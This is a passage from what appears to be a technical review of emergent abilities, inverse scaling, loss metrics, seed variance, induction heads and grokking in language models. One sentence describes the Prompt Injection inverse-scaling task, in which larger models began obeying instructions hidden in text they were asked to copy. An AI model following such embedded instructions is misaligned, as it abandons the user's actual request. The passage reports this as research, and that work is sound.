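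Wu and Lo explain the hard questions by distractors. Their example from MMLU says that by the second law of thermodynamics, heat doesn't flow from one of four options. On average, models below the threshold gave these probabilities:

| Option | Probability |
|---|---|
| A. Hot to cold ever | 0.24 |
| B. Cold to hot ever | 0.29 |
| C. Hot to cold without external energy | 0.29 |
| D. Cold to hot without external energy (correct) | 0.18 |

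Option C would be right if the question did not contain "doesn't", and Wu and Lo conclude that small models overlook the word. The evidence for this misreading is weak. Option B was just as probable as C, and a model that overlooked the word would not choose B, because heat doesn't flow from cold to hot on its own. The two hot-to-cold options together received a probability of only 0.53.

For the easy questions, Wu and Lo point to deep double descent, in which a network's error on new data falls, rises as the network starts to overfit its training data, and falls again as the network grows further. The curves look alike, but Wu and Lo don't show that the mid-sized models were overfitting.

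Sorting the questions by average score could also have produced part of the pattern. Suppose a small, a medium and a large model answer four-option questions without reading them. The small and large models give every option a probability of 0.25. The medium model gives 0.70 to an arbitrary letter and 0.10 to each of the others, so it favours the correct letter on a quarter of the questions. Those questions get the highest average scores and are classed as easy. On them, the probability of the correct answer follows an inverted U as the models grow, from 0.25 to 0.70 and back to 0.25. On the other questions it follows a U, from 0.25 to 0.10 and back to 0.25. The average over the whole test is 0.25 for every model.

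The Pythia probabilities fit this explanation fairly well. The 160-million-parameter model is unlikely to have known where chocolate comes from when the larger one did not. More likely, it had stronger preferences among the answer letters. Wu and Lo could have checked by ranking the questions with half of the small models and plotting the scores of the other half, but they report no such test.

Some of their results suggest that the errors are more than noise. When they sorted the questions by accuracy instead, models below the threshold scored close to zero on the hardest group. If 20 models guessed independently among four options, all would be wrong on only 0.3% of questions, so the models must have shared many mistakes. Distractors that appealed to most models would explain this, but so would a shared preference for certain answer letters. Wu and Lo also found no such curves on ARC, HellaSwag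 and a test of story understanding. But models improved steadily on those tests, so real differences in difficulty would have influenced the ranking more.

The U-shape also depends on how answers are scored. When Wu and Lo used accuracy, it was no longer clear, because scores on the hardest questions stayed near zero. When they used the correct answer's unnormalised probability, the falls disappeared on the arithmetic and Persian tests.

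### Forecasting from the two groups

Wu and Lo turned the pattern into a forecasting method called Slice-and-Sandwich, which uses only the models below the point where accuracy takes off. It has four steps:

1. Divide the questions into three groups by difficulty.
2. Plot the scores of the easy and hard groups against the logarithm of training compute. Fit a fifth-degree polynomial to the easy group and a quadratic to the hard one.
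3. Extend both curves to larger models and average them, on the assumption that the score for the whole test lies between the two.
4. Convert the result to accuracy with a straight line fitted to the small models, and shift it so that their average predicted accuracy matches their actual average.

On MMLU, Slice-and-Sandwich forecast the rise in accuracy, while the usual method of fitting an S-shaped curve to accuracy did not. On arithmetic, the S-shaped curve did reasonably well but missed the acceleration that Slice-and-Sandwich captured. On a BIG-Bench test of analogies, the S-shaped curve gave a flat line, while Slice-and-Sandwich predicted a rise that was somewhat too large. Wu and Lo judge these forecasts mainly by eye, so it is hard to say how much more accurate Slice-and-Sandwich is.

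The forecasts also rely on choices that make a rise likely. A quadratic that has fallen and begun to level off must turn upwards. Wu and Lo chose the degrees of the polynomials to suit the shapes they had already seen, and higher degrees did not forecast well. Limiting the data to models up to 2 × 10²² FLOP also spoiled the fifth-degree forecast for MMLU. The most serious problem for a practical forecaster is that Wu and Lo found the cutoff by looking at the accuracy of the larger models, so someone who had only the small ones would not know how close they were to the jump.

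A simpler version uses only the hard questions, extending their quadratic and raising it to match the overall score at the cutoff. It did better than the S-shaped curve on MMLU and the Persian questions but worse on arithmetic. If the result holds up, a turn in the scores on hard questions may be a useful warning even when the average is still flat.

### When small models beat large ones on ordinary tests

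Contest entrants looked for tasks that large models fail at, so their results do not show how common inverse scaling is elsewhere. Recent cases on standard tests include the falling scores in Sun and Wang's survey and the rising loss that Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues found on word problems.

In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) looked for the effect in individual questions. He ran 31 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks. On 115 of the problems (7.7%), models with up to 10 billion parameters outscored those with at least 70 billion by an average of 28 percentage points.

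Hakim blames overlong answers, in which large models elaborate until they make a mistake. To test this, he gave the 115 problems to three small and four larger models with different instructions.

| Instruction | Small models | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on length | 84.4% | 40.2% |
| Answer briefly | 81.3% | 66.5% |
| Give only the answer | 69.5% | 61.7% |

The large models gained 26 points when asked to be brief, so misreading is unlikely to be the main cause of their wrong answers. If they had misread the problems, they should mostly have given the same wrong answers in fewer words. The small models also answered most of these problems correctly, whereas under the distractor account they would have been guessing.

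Length may not be the main cause either. The multiple-choice prompt without a limit consisted only of the question and the word "Answer", while the brief version also asked for a letter. Hakim's scoring program marked a reply wrong if it could not find a choice in it, so some of the gain may come from the program finding a choice in more replies. The mathematical word problems avoid this difficulty because their answers are numbers. On those problems, the small models led by 13 points without a limit, and the large models led by eight with the brief prompt, but only 13 of the 115 problems were mathematical word problems.

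Hakim also chose the problems because large models had failed them under the original prompt. Some of those failures would have been due to chance, so the models would probably have done better under almost any new wording. He could have measured this effect with a reworded prompt that did not ask for brevity. His group of large models is also narrow. The paper reports 11 models with at least 70 billion parameters but lists only four, all from the Llama family.

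### Naming the distractor in advance

Researchers who name a distractor only after seeing the curve can explain almost any result. They can say that the models learned the distractor task if scores fall, that they learned the real task if scores rise, and that the two effects cancel if scores stay flat. Wei, Kim and colleagues list a plausible distractor even for Repetitive Algebra, on which PaLM's scores only rose, so naming a distractor is not enough to predict a fall.

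The contest only partly tested whether inverse scaling seen in GPT-3 also appears in other models. Entrants had seen GPT-3's scores before they submitted, but not those of the private models, and most of the winning tasks showed inverse scaling on most model families. However, the judges used the private models' results to choose the winners, which favoured tasks where the pattern held up. The 88 losing entries do not show how often the pattern failed, because the judges also considered each task's importance and novelty.

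The wrong-reading account passes a stricter test on negation, where the distractor's answer is known before running a model. For GPT-3, the scores on ordinary questions predict most of the fall on negated ones. But the prediction doesn't extend to every kind of negation. Zhang and colleagues found no clear inverse scaling when they negated a question with a prefix such as "un-" or by changing "can" to "cannot".

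Nobody has yet done the same for the hard questions in MMLU, which would make a good test because they have four options. A question with two options has only one wrong answer, so models that err choose it whatever the cause. With four options, misreading should lead models to choose one particular wrong option more often than the others, and a researcher could predict which one beforehand. The small models showed no such preference in the heat-flow example.

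Even when researchers identify the distractor correctly, they can't tell from it when the stage will begin or end. McKenzie and colleagues say they do not know how to predict the scale at which a falling score will start to rise. The order of the stages can also vary. On Prompt Injection, models improved up to about 10²¹ training FLOP as they learned to copy or capitalise sentences as asked, then got worse as they began to obey the instructions hidden in those sentences.

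## What the loss on the correct answer shows and what it hides

When a score stays at chance over several model sizes, the models may have been getting closer to the right answer all along, or they may have learned nothing useful about the questions until the larger sizes. The loss on the correct answer changes whenever that answer's probability does, and on many tasks it falls while the score stays at chance. This fall doesn't settle which explanation is right, because a model can make the correct answer more probable without getting any better at choosing it.

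### Six tasks that looked flat

In an appendix to their 2022 paper, Wei and colleagues plotted the loss beside the usual score for six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA's scores had jumped. They expected one of two outcomes. If the loss stayed flat wherever the score was near chance, the smaller models weren't getting better at the task. If the loss fell there, the smaller models were improving, but the score didn't show it until models reached some critical size.

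On all six tasks, the loss improved with scale even while the models performed poorly. Three of the tasks ask for a written answer: a modified form of arithmetic, transliteration from the International Phonetic Alphabet, and unscrambling words. LaMDA models trained with up to about 10²² FLOP got nearly all of these wrong. On the other three, which are classification tasks, accuracy was close to guessing. Wei and colleagues concluded that exact match, BLEU and accuracy can all hide consistent improvement, which is much of what their critics argued a year later. Wei and colleagues still called the abilities emergent, because they could not predict the jumps from the falling loss.

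On the three tasks with written answers, the loss curve also bends at the size where the scores start to rise sharply. After this bend, or "elbow", the loss falls faster. A power law would not produce an elbow, because its drops get smaller with each tenfold increase in compute, for example from 4 to 2, then 1, then 0.5. A loss with an elbow might instead go from 4 to 3.8, 3.6 and then 1.8. Compounding errors could explain the jump in the scores but not an elbow in the loss, so the elbow is better evidence of a real change. However, LaMDA's three largest models are about five times apart in training compute, which is too far to show how sharp the bend was.

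For the classification tasks, Wei and colleagues plotted the average log-probability of the wrong options as well as the right one. While accuracy stayed at chance, both rose as the models grew. At a certain size the two curves separated, and accuracy climbed substantially from there. One of the three tasks, on logical arguments, has only 32 questions, so its curves are noisy.

Both averages can rise even though the probabilities of the options must add up to one. They attribute this to larger models producing less extreme probabilities. Suppose a small model answers two questions with two options each, and gives the right option a probability of 0.99 on the first and 0.01 on the second. Its average loss is 2.31 on the right options and also 2.31 on the wrong ones. A larger model that gives every option 0.50 has a loss of 0.69 on both. The loss on the correct answer has improved by 1.6, although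 the larger model is no better at telling right options from wrong ones. Du and colleagues noted the same weakness in the Brier score. Some of the early improvement on the classification tasks may have arisen this way, so it is weak evidence of hidden progress.

### Learning what an answer looks like

The plain loss can also mislead when a wrong answer gains probability along with the right one, as in the Copenhagen example. The table gives invented numbers for a two-option question where both answers gain probability in the same proportion.

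| | Small model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right option | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Probability of the wrong option | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| Loss on the correct answer | 6.91 | 4.61 |
| Total probability of both options | 0.003 | 0.03 |
| Normalised probability of the right option | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The larger model gives the right option ten times the probability that the smaller model does, and its loss is a third lower. But it also gives the wrong option ten times the probability, and both models get the question wrong. The loss fell because the larger model has learned what an answer looks like, even though it hasn't learned which option is right.

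A simple identity separates these two kinds of learning. Let T be the total probability of all the options and q the normalised answer probability. The correct option's plain probability is T × q, so

loss on the correct answer = −log T − log q.

In the example, the small model's loss of 6.91 is 5.81 + 1.10, and the larger model's loss of 4.61 is 3.51 + 1.10. All the improvement is in the first term. That term falls when a model learns what kind of answer is needed, while the second reflects how strongly it prefers the right one. (The identity fails if the evaluator adjusts the probabilities for length in one term and not in the other.)

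This offers another possible explanation for the elbow in LaMDA's loss on the arithmetic task. The early improvement may have come from better formatting, and the later, faster improvement from better calculation. If so, the small models made no hidden progress in arithmetic, which would fit the original claim of emergence better than the critics' account. The loss alone can't show whether this explanation is right. The task isn't multiple choice, so someone would have to choose some plausible wrong answers and measure their probabilities too.

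Larger models can have a lower loss than smaller ones even on text with no right answer to learn. Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) found this in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, which tested OPT, a family of open models from Meta with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They were looking for text to which larger models would assign a lower probability than smaller ones, so they took film subtitles and replaced between 20% and 100% of the tokens with random ones. Larger models still assigned the text a higher probability, even when every token was random. The researchers suggest that larger models are better at continuing in the manner of whatever came before, including noise.

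They next measured the probability that models assigned to the wrong options in 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, expecting it to fall as models grew. Instead, both the wrong and the right options became more probable. We should therefore expect a larger model to have a lower loss on the correct answer, whether or not it can answer the question.

The first term reflects more than format, though. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 collections of text to find out which measurements on small models best predict which of two collections will produce the more accurate model at one billion parameters. At small sizes, the plain probability of the right option and the total probability of all the options were better predictors on five of the ten tests than measures that penalise probability on wrong options. On the other five, the choice of measure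 made little difference.

The total does not indicate which option is right, so its success is surprising. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that it reflects how much text from the relevant field a model was trained on. A model that readily names capitals, even the wrong ones, was probably trained on a lot of geography. Over the last tenfold increase in compute before the target size, accuracy and the measures that penalise wrong options tended to become the better guides. This is consistent with models first learning the material around a question and later learning to choose between the answers. However, the study compared collections of text and does not show that one kind of learning leads to the other.

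### Where right and wrong options separate

OPT is well suited to following the two kinds of learning because models of all its sizes were trained on the same 300 billion tokens with the same tokeniser. Xia and colleagues tested six sizes at 18 to 36 checkpoints each on the 74 tasks, with two solved examples in every prompt. Models of different sizes had about the same average accuracy across the tasks when they had the same perplexity on held-out text. Du and colleagues later found much the same with their own models.

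To study jumps, they picked 12 tasks on which the final models improved steadily with size and six on which the models improved suddenly. BIG-Bench's linearity and breakthroughness scores weren't enough to identify these tasks, so they also checked the curves by eye.

On the six sudden tasks, accuracy rose steeply once a model's perplexity on general text fell below 8, which is a pretraining loss of about 2.08. For the models with 30 and 175 billion parameters, the gap between the right and wrong options began to widen at the same point. This loss is close to the threshold of 2.2 that Du and colleagues report, but the two teams used different texts and tokenisers, so the match may be chance. On the 12 steady tasks, right and wrong options both became more probable over most of the range, and their probabilities separated only at the end. The same pattern appears in LaMDA and OPT, model families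 from different companies.

Xia and colleagues conclude that accuracy improves because the right and wrong options diverge, not because models learn to give wrong options a lower probability. But accuracy on the 12 steady tasks had been rising well before the two curves visibly separated, which an average gap too small to see can explain. Suppose that on a two-option test the difference in log-probability between the right and wrong options follows a bell curve across questions, with a standard deviation of 1. An average difference of zero gives an accuracy of 50%, a difference of 0.25 gives 60%, and a difference of 0.5 gives 69%. A gap of 0.25 would be easy to miss on a plot that covers several units of log-probability. The separation that Wei and colleagues saw in LaMDA may also have begun at smaller model sizes than their plots suggest.

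On the six sudden tasks, Xia and colleagues found that accuracy jumped at the largest sizes when they compared the final models, but grew gradually across the checkpoints. They take this as support for the view that jumps become gradual increases when measured more finely. The difference is probably partly due to how the models are spaced. They tested no OPT model between 30 and 175 billion parameters, but the largest model's 32 checkpoints pass through the range of pretraining loss between those two sizes.

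This result is weaker than it sounds, for reasons the paper partly acknowledges. Accuracy on individual tasks fluctuated a lot during training, so a modest jump could have gone unnoticed. Averaging makes jumps even harder to see, because if six tasks each jump at a different point, their average rises smoothly.

The six tasks are also an odd sample. Only three of them are on the list of emergent tasks that Wei and colleagues published: describing lines of code, judging how phrases are related, and matching Swahili proverbs with English ones. Two others are on their list of tasks that improve smoothly, and the sixth, on Taoism, is listed as having too few questions. Three of the 12 "steady" tasks, on figures of speech, common misconceptions and strange stories, are on the emergent list. Which tasks seem to jump depends a good deal on the model family, so smooth growth on these six is weak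 evidence about the best-known cases of 2022.

### Text that becomes less probable again

If models pass through a stage of misreading, the loss should rise and then fall, as in the beagle example. Averaged over many tasks, the OPT results show no such reversal, since right and wrong options both kept becoming more probable. Xia and colleagues did find reversals elsewhere.

One example comes from ordinary prose. The researchers tracked the probability of about 100,000 tokens from old books during training. After the first tenth of training, the probability of some tokens fell in the 1.3-billion-parameter model. In larger models, the probability of those same tokens also fell but then recovered. Because the researchers chose the tokens using one model and saw the recovery in others, the selection of tokens is less likely to have created the pattern than the sorting of questions into easy and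 hard was in Wu and Lo's comparison. But they could not find what the tokens had in common, by part of speech or position, so they could not identify a distractor that would explain the decline.

The other reversal is easier to interpret. They generated text one token at a time, choosing tokens to which the 125-million-parameter model gave much more probability than the 30-billion-parameter model did. The results were mostly grammatical but made little sense. For example, the method continued "Fortunately, the day wasn't all" with "that great", when a sensible continuation would be something like "that bad". Early in training, the probability of such text rose in models of every size. It then stayed at that level in the smallest model but fell again in the larger ones.

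That is close to the pattern the wrong-reading account predicts, in which small models stop at a stage that larger ones pass through. The method was bound to find text that separates the two models it used, but the sizes in between also lined up in order, as did models from another family, GPT-Neo, and the method guaranteed neither result. This evidence comes from free-running text, so it doesn't show that models go through such a stage on test questions.

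### From log-probability to accuracy

In 2024 Schaeffer and colleagues looked for the point at which a measurement stops following scale closely. The team included all three researchers who wrote the 2023 "mirage" paper. They tested five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how closely a score correlated with training compute across the models in a family, and repeated the calculation for each step between the log-probability and the final mark.

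The table gives their results for the harder part of ARC, the science test. They describe the results on the other benchmarks as similar. The table uses rank correlation, which is 1 if every increase in compute brings a higher score.

| Step | What it depends on | Questions with a correlation above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the right option | Right option only | About 90% |
| Plain probability | Right option only | About 90% |
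| Normalised probability | All the options | About 40% |
| Brier score | All the options | About 40% |
| Accuracy | Which option is highest | Fewer still |

Turning a log-probability into a probability changes no rankings, so the second step leaves the rank correlation unchanged. The large drop comes at the third step, when the wrong options enter the calculation. The measures had the same order in at least 82% of cases across benchmarks, model families and ways of summarising the correlations.

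Their example shows why the wrong options matter so much. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a four-option question a probability of 0.4. The model is right if the remaining 0.6 is divided equally, because each wrong option then has only 0.2, but it is wrong if a single wrong option has all 0.6. The normalised probability of the right answer determines the result on its own only when it is above 0.5, where the model must be right, or below 0.25, where a model choosing among four options must be wrong.

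Schaeffer and colleagues found, like the OPT researchers, that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together. But among questions with the same probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. These differences do not cancel out over a whole test, because moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the score on a question only if one of them is close to overtaking the right answer. The average probability of wrong options therefore does not determine the average score.

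The result also qualifies the 2023 paper, in which LaMDA's jumps disappeared when performance was measured with the Brier score. That score is continuous, but it is computed from the normalised probabilities, which have already lost most of their connection with compute, and using a continuous score does not restore it.

Larger models are better at producing plausible text of any kind, as the random subtitles suggest, and this may be largely why the log-probability of the correct answer follows compute on 90% of questions. Normalising removes that general improvement, and what remains is harder to predict because it concerns the question actually asked. This is a reason to doubt that the log-probability is the true measure of ability and that every later step adds distortion.

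The correlations can't reveal phases either. Normalised probabilities that rise steadily, such as 0.26, 0.42, 0.58, 0.74, 0.90, have a rank correlation of 1 with compute, and so do ones that barely rise and then jump, such as 0.26, 0.27, 0.28, 0.29, 0.90. A series that dips and recovers, such as 0.50, 0.35, 0.20, 0.45, 0.90, has a correlation of 0.3, and so does the zigzag 0.40, 0.30, 0.60, 0.35, 0.50. The many questions that lost their correlation at the third step may include misreadings that larger models corrected, or they may just be noisy. To find out, someone would have to look at the shapes of the curves.

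### A procedure for detecting phases

None of these studies was designed to choose between the four accounts, but their methods can be combined into a test that would.

1. Take models from one family that trained on the same text with the same tokeniser. Include several sizes between the last one at chance and the first one clearly above it, each trained to the end of its own schedule and with more than one seed. Magnusson and colleagues found that runs differing only in seed could vary with a standard deviation of up to two points of accuracy, even at one billion parameters.
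2. Before running anything, write down which wrong option a misreading would lead to on each question. For written answers, supply the wrong answers as well. A model that forgets to carry, for example, would answer 75 to 47 + 38.
3. Record the log-probability of the full text of every option. If the test uses letters, rotate the options through all the positions, so that a preference for one letter cancels out.
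4. For each question, calculate the total probability of the options, the normalised probability of each one, and the margin, which is the right option's probability minus that of the most probable wrong one.
5. Repeat the measurement with each set of options attached to an unrelated question. Any improvement that also appears there has nothing to do with answering the question.
6. Plot the averages against training compute, and then again against pretraining loss. If the questions seem to fall into groups, sort them with half of the models and draw the curves with the other half.

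A plot of the normalised loss needs a reference line at the value for an even guess, which is 0.69 for two options and 1.39 for four. Models that ignore the questions cannot average less than this unless something in the options gives the answer away. A fall from 2.31 to 0.69 on a two-option test may therefore not reflect any knowledge of the answers, while a fall from 1.39 to 1.30 on a four-option test is a small but real gain, given enough questions. A model can also know something and still be above the line. For example, a model that always gives its chosen option a probability of 0.99 and is right on 60% of two-option questions has a loss of 1.85. The plot should therefore also include the average normalised probability of the right option, which is 0.60 for this model, compared with 0.50 for an even guess.

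With those lines in place, the four accounts predict different curves.

| Normalised probability of the right option | Wrong options | Account it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Climbs steadily at sizes where accuracy is still at chance | Lose probability gradually | The metric produced the jump |
| Stays at the guessing level, then climbs over a narrow range of sizes | None gains much before the climb | The ability arrives in a phase |
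| Starts to climb at the same pretraining loss in models of different sizes | None gains much before the climb | The threshold lies in pretraining loss |
| Falls below the guessing level, then recovers | The one named in advance gains, then loses | Models pass through a wrong reading |

A plain loss that falls throughout is compatible with every row, so it has settled little. The second and third rows can both be true of the same task when all the models train on the same amount of text. In the last row, which wrong option gains probability matters more than the dip. If the probability goes to different wrong options with no pattern, as it largely did in the heat-flow question, the models may only have become more confident in their guesses.

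It is hardest to tell a steep slope from a break. Testing one model on either side of the rise isn't enough, and neither is training a single seed at each size. If several models fall within the rise and have intermediate normalised probabilities, the change is a slope over that range. If runs of the same size divide into successes and failures, as Zhao and colleagues found, averaging them would produce a slope that no single run follows.

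The DataDecide models come closest to meeting these requirements. They span 14 sizes, each on average about one and a half times as large as the one before, and Magnusson and colleagues planned to release more than 30,000 checkpoints along with the text. But they stopped the second and third runs early at every size except the largest. The largest model also has only one billion parameters, so most of the tasks that started the argument may still be too hard for it.

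## Whether single training runs change suddenly

Most scaling curves include only one trained model at each size. That model may not be representative of others its size, because two runs of the same training recipe can produce models with different skills. A run can also include sudden changes that don't show up in the average loss.

### Many runs of the same recipe

Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. For each size, they trained 200 models that differed only in their random seed. At many sizes, the models fell into two clusters, those that could add the longer numbers and those that mostly could not. As the models got wider or deeper, the most common score jumped. The average score rose more gradually, and so did the share of runs that got over 20% of the sums right, except for a sharp change between two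 and three layers.

To see how this affects a scaling curve, suppose that a failed run always scores 2%, and that successful runs become more common and more accurate as models grow.

| Model size | Share of runs that succeed | Score of a successful run | Average over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 40% | 6% |
| 2 | 30% | 50% | 16% |
| 3 | 50% | 60% | 31% |
| 4 | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| 5 | 90% | 80% | 72% |

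A researcher who trains one model of each size might get scores of 2, 2, 2, 70 and 80, which look like a sudden new ability. Another might get 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80, which look like steady improvement. With these shares, 57% of such series would jump once from failure to success, and 41% would fall at least once. Only 1% would climb steadily, as the average over all runs does.

Zhao and colleagues plotted some sudden curves and some nearly straight ones for their counting task. These came from the most extreme of 250 seeds, so they show the range of outcomes but not how common each one is. The models on one curve share a seed number, but that number produces unrelated starting parameters at different sizes, so each point is effectively a separate random sample. The size at which a published curve jumps may therefore be partly due to chance.

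Compounding errors could in principle have created the two clusters. A model that gets each of 40 digits right with a probability of 0.95 completes 13% of the sums, while one with a probability of 0.999 completes 96%. Their losses on the worst token of each answer would be close, at about 0.05 and 0.001. Zhao and colleagues also measured this loss, and the real models still formed two clusters, which means that they differed in what they had learned.

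The MMLU experiment used models closer to ordinary language models, but its results are harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5 models, reset the parameters of the final attention layer and the output layer to random values, and trained the models further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU made up 5% of the text, nearly all the models with 0.5 billion parameters scored close to zero. With 10% MMLU, some still scored close to zero, while others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. With more than 20%, all of them scored around 25% or better. The models with 1.5 billion parameters already did so with 10% MMLU.

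A score near zero on four-option questions means the model usually failed to give a valid answer. The clusters therefore mainly separate models that had learned the answer format from models that had not, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. The loss also formed clusters, so the cutoff in accuracy did not create them. But the result is weak evidence that models learn the knowledge tested by MMLU all at once. All the runs started from the same pretrained network, so they may vary differently from models trained separately from scratch.

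In the grammar experiment, models learned to turn statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, so "The dog that can swim will bark" becomes "Will the dog that can swim bark?". A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary and gives "Can the dog that swim will bark?". The training questions fitted both rules, but the test questions fitted only the correct one. When 90% of the other training sentences had a structure that favoured the correct rule, three-layer models scored about 70% on the test. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%, so they had learned the simpler rule and applied it consistently.

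Someone who trained one model of each size could thus have seen accuracy fall from 70% to 0% and concluded that larger models misread the task. An average over many runs can also mislead. On the counting task, average accuracy fell over some size ranges because fewer runs succeeded, while the successful runs did not get worse.

Differences between seeds may matter less in larger models. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models that differed only in seed. Early in training the models quickly became more alike, then diverged sharply. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, with faster convergence at larger sizes, but the smaller ones never did. Predictions converged more reliably for frequent words than for rare ones, so models that agree on general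 text could still differ greatly on a rare skill.

### Induction heads

Researchers have to follow models during training to tell whether the successful ones learned the skill suddenly or gradually, because two clusters among finished models could appear either way. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) tracked 34 transformers and found a sudden change early in training.

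The change involves attention heads, the parts of a transformer layer that set how much each earlier token contributes to the processing of the current one. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated sequences. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, the head makes B more probable. In ordinary transformers, this takes two heads in different layers. The first adds information about the previous token to each token. The second, the induction head, uses this information to find the B that followed the earlier A.

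Olsson and colleagues measured how much a model benefits from earlier text by subtracting its loss on the 500th token of a passage from its loss on the 50th. The difference was below 0.15 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) until the models had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. It rose to about 0.4 by five billion tokens and stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the overall training loss fell visibly faster for a while.

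The researchers measured this change in loss throughout, so the choice of metric did not produce it. How sudden it looks depends on whether the plot shows training on a linear or logarithmic scale. For the large models, the change took up 1–2% of training, but the amount of text they had seen doubled during that time.

The new mechanism improved some predictions but made others worse. In the opening of a Harry Potter book, the last part of "Dursleys" became easier to predict because the name had already appeared several times. "Potter" became harder to predict in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then. The loss on a correct token can therefore rise when a model learns something useful, as it also does when a model learns a distractor task.

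The evidence that induction heads caused the improvement is strong for small models. One-layer transformers cannot normally form these heads, and they improved little. When Olsson and colleagues changed the design so that a single layer could form them, one-layer models improved too, and deeper models improved earlier. Removing the heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of the benefit they got from earlier text. For the largest models, the researchers removed no heads and had only about 15 checkpoints, so they could show only that the heads and the benefit appeared together.

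Experiments on simpler problems give similar results. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that the drop in loss came from three of the 19 quantities that described a minimal model, and that training those three alone gave nearly the same result. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a very simple task in which a network had to choose among five labels, two of which appeared in its input. The network first learned to guess between those two, and then suddenly learned to choose the right one almost every time.

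Sudden change during training does not have to produce a jump between model sizes. In Olsson and colleagues' experiments, the benefit from earlier text was about the same in models of many sizes, provided they had more than one layer. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that model size made no significant difference to when the heads began to form. The timing depended on B, the number of passages the model processes per update, and C, the length of each passage in tokens:

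training tokens at onset ≈ 570,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38.

The formula gives about 46 million tokens with 16 passages of 1,024 tokens per update, and about 0.8 billion with 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens. It fitted models from 50 million to seven billion parameters. Repeating six of the training set-ups with two more seeds changed the onset little. The heads formed more steeply the more often pairs of tokens recurred within a passage, and they did not form at all with passages of 16 tokens or fewer.

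### Sudden in each run, gradual across runs

Other experiments found that skills appear at much less regular times. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied five sizes of Pythia model, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs of each size, each with a different random seed. It tested each skill with a single prompt, such as one that repeats an earlier string of numbers, and recorded the first checkpoint at which the model gave the right next token the highest probability. All the models with 160 or 410 million parameters learned to continue the repeated string, but some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied a great deal between runs of the same size.

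The probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between neighbouring checkpoints, which are about two billion training tokens apart, or 0.7% of the run. The jump was therefore not caused by counting a prediction as correct only when the right token was the most probable one. A skill appeared at slightly different times on different prompts, so an average over many prompts would look somewhat less abrupt.

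This result helps explain why the share of successful models rises gradually. Suppose that models of one size acquire a skill suddenly, at random times between 50,000 and 250,000 updates, and that training stops at 143,000. About 47% of the finished models will have the skill. If larger models learn it in half the time, all of them will have it. If researchers train only one model of each size, this gradual rise from 47% to 100% could look like a jump or like no change.

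Baherwani and colleagues traced the jumps to attention. They took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the checkpoint just after a skill appeared and imposed them on the checkpoint just before. This restored most of the missing performance, although they had chosen the heads for their effect on that same prompt. In a separate experiment, each output of a small model depended on three of 16 input bits. The total loss fell in steps, and each step came as the model learned which bits determined one output. When they biased attention towards the right bits from the start, the model learned smoothly and almost immediately, so the steps came from having to find those bits.

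Baherwani and colleagues' finding is in some tension with the regular timing that Aoyama and colleagues report, because continuing a repeated string relies on heads much like induction heads. But Aoyama and colleagues recorded when the strongest head began to form, while Baherwani and colleagues recorded when the whole model got a particular prompt right. The head could begin to form at a predictable time even if the model gets the prompt right much later in some runs.

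### Gradual progress beneath grokking

A sudden improvement can also have a gradual cause inside the model. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on problems such as arithmetic with a limited set of examples. Some networks learned the training examples but still did no better than chance on new ones. After much more training on the same examples, they reached perfect scores on the new ones too. Power and colleagues called this delayed improvement grokking.

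Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a small transformer does modular addition, which is like addition on a clock face (on a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2). The trained network represents numbers as angles and adds them by rotating around a circle. Knowing this, the researchers could measure how far the mechanism had developed at each earlier checkpoint.

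Nanda and colleagues divided training into three stages. The network first memorises the training examples. It then gradually builds the rotation mechanism, while scores on new examples hardly change. Finally, it loses the memorised solution, and scores on new examples improve sharply. They conclude that grokking is not a sudden shift, because the rotation mechanism had been growing throughout the second stage.

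This smoothness is in the network's internal mechanism, unlike the smoothness that Schaeffer and colleagues found by rescoring answers. Researchers had to understand the finished network before they could find it, so someone watching the run for the first time would not have known what to measure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, notes that researchers typically derive such progress measures from the end of training and then apply them to earlier stages.

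Grokking also depends on how researchers set up training. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced it in tasks involving images, language and molecules, and eliminated it from arithmetic tasks. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the size of the starting parameters controls whether it occurs. Pretraining is quite unlike these experiments, which repeat a small set of examples many times. The OPT models, for example, trained on 180 billion distinct tokens and saw each fewer than twice on average. Grokking shows that a model can make internal progress while its score stays flat, but it is a poor guide to how often this happens in large language models.

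### Changes hidden in the average loss

The smooth loss of a whole training run could conceal many separate changes. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, searched for them without deciding in advance which skills to look for. Their method follows the loss on each token separately. It then attributes each change in that loss to the movement of the parameters along particular directions:

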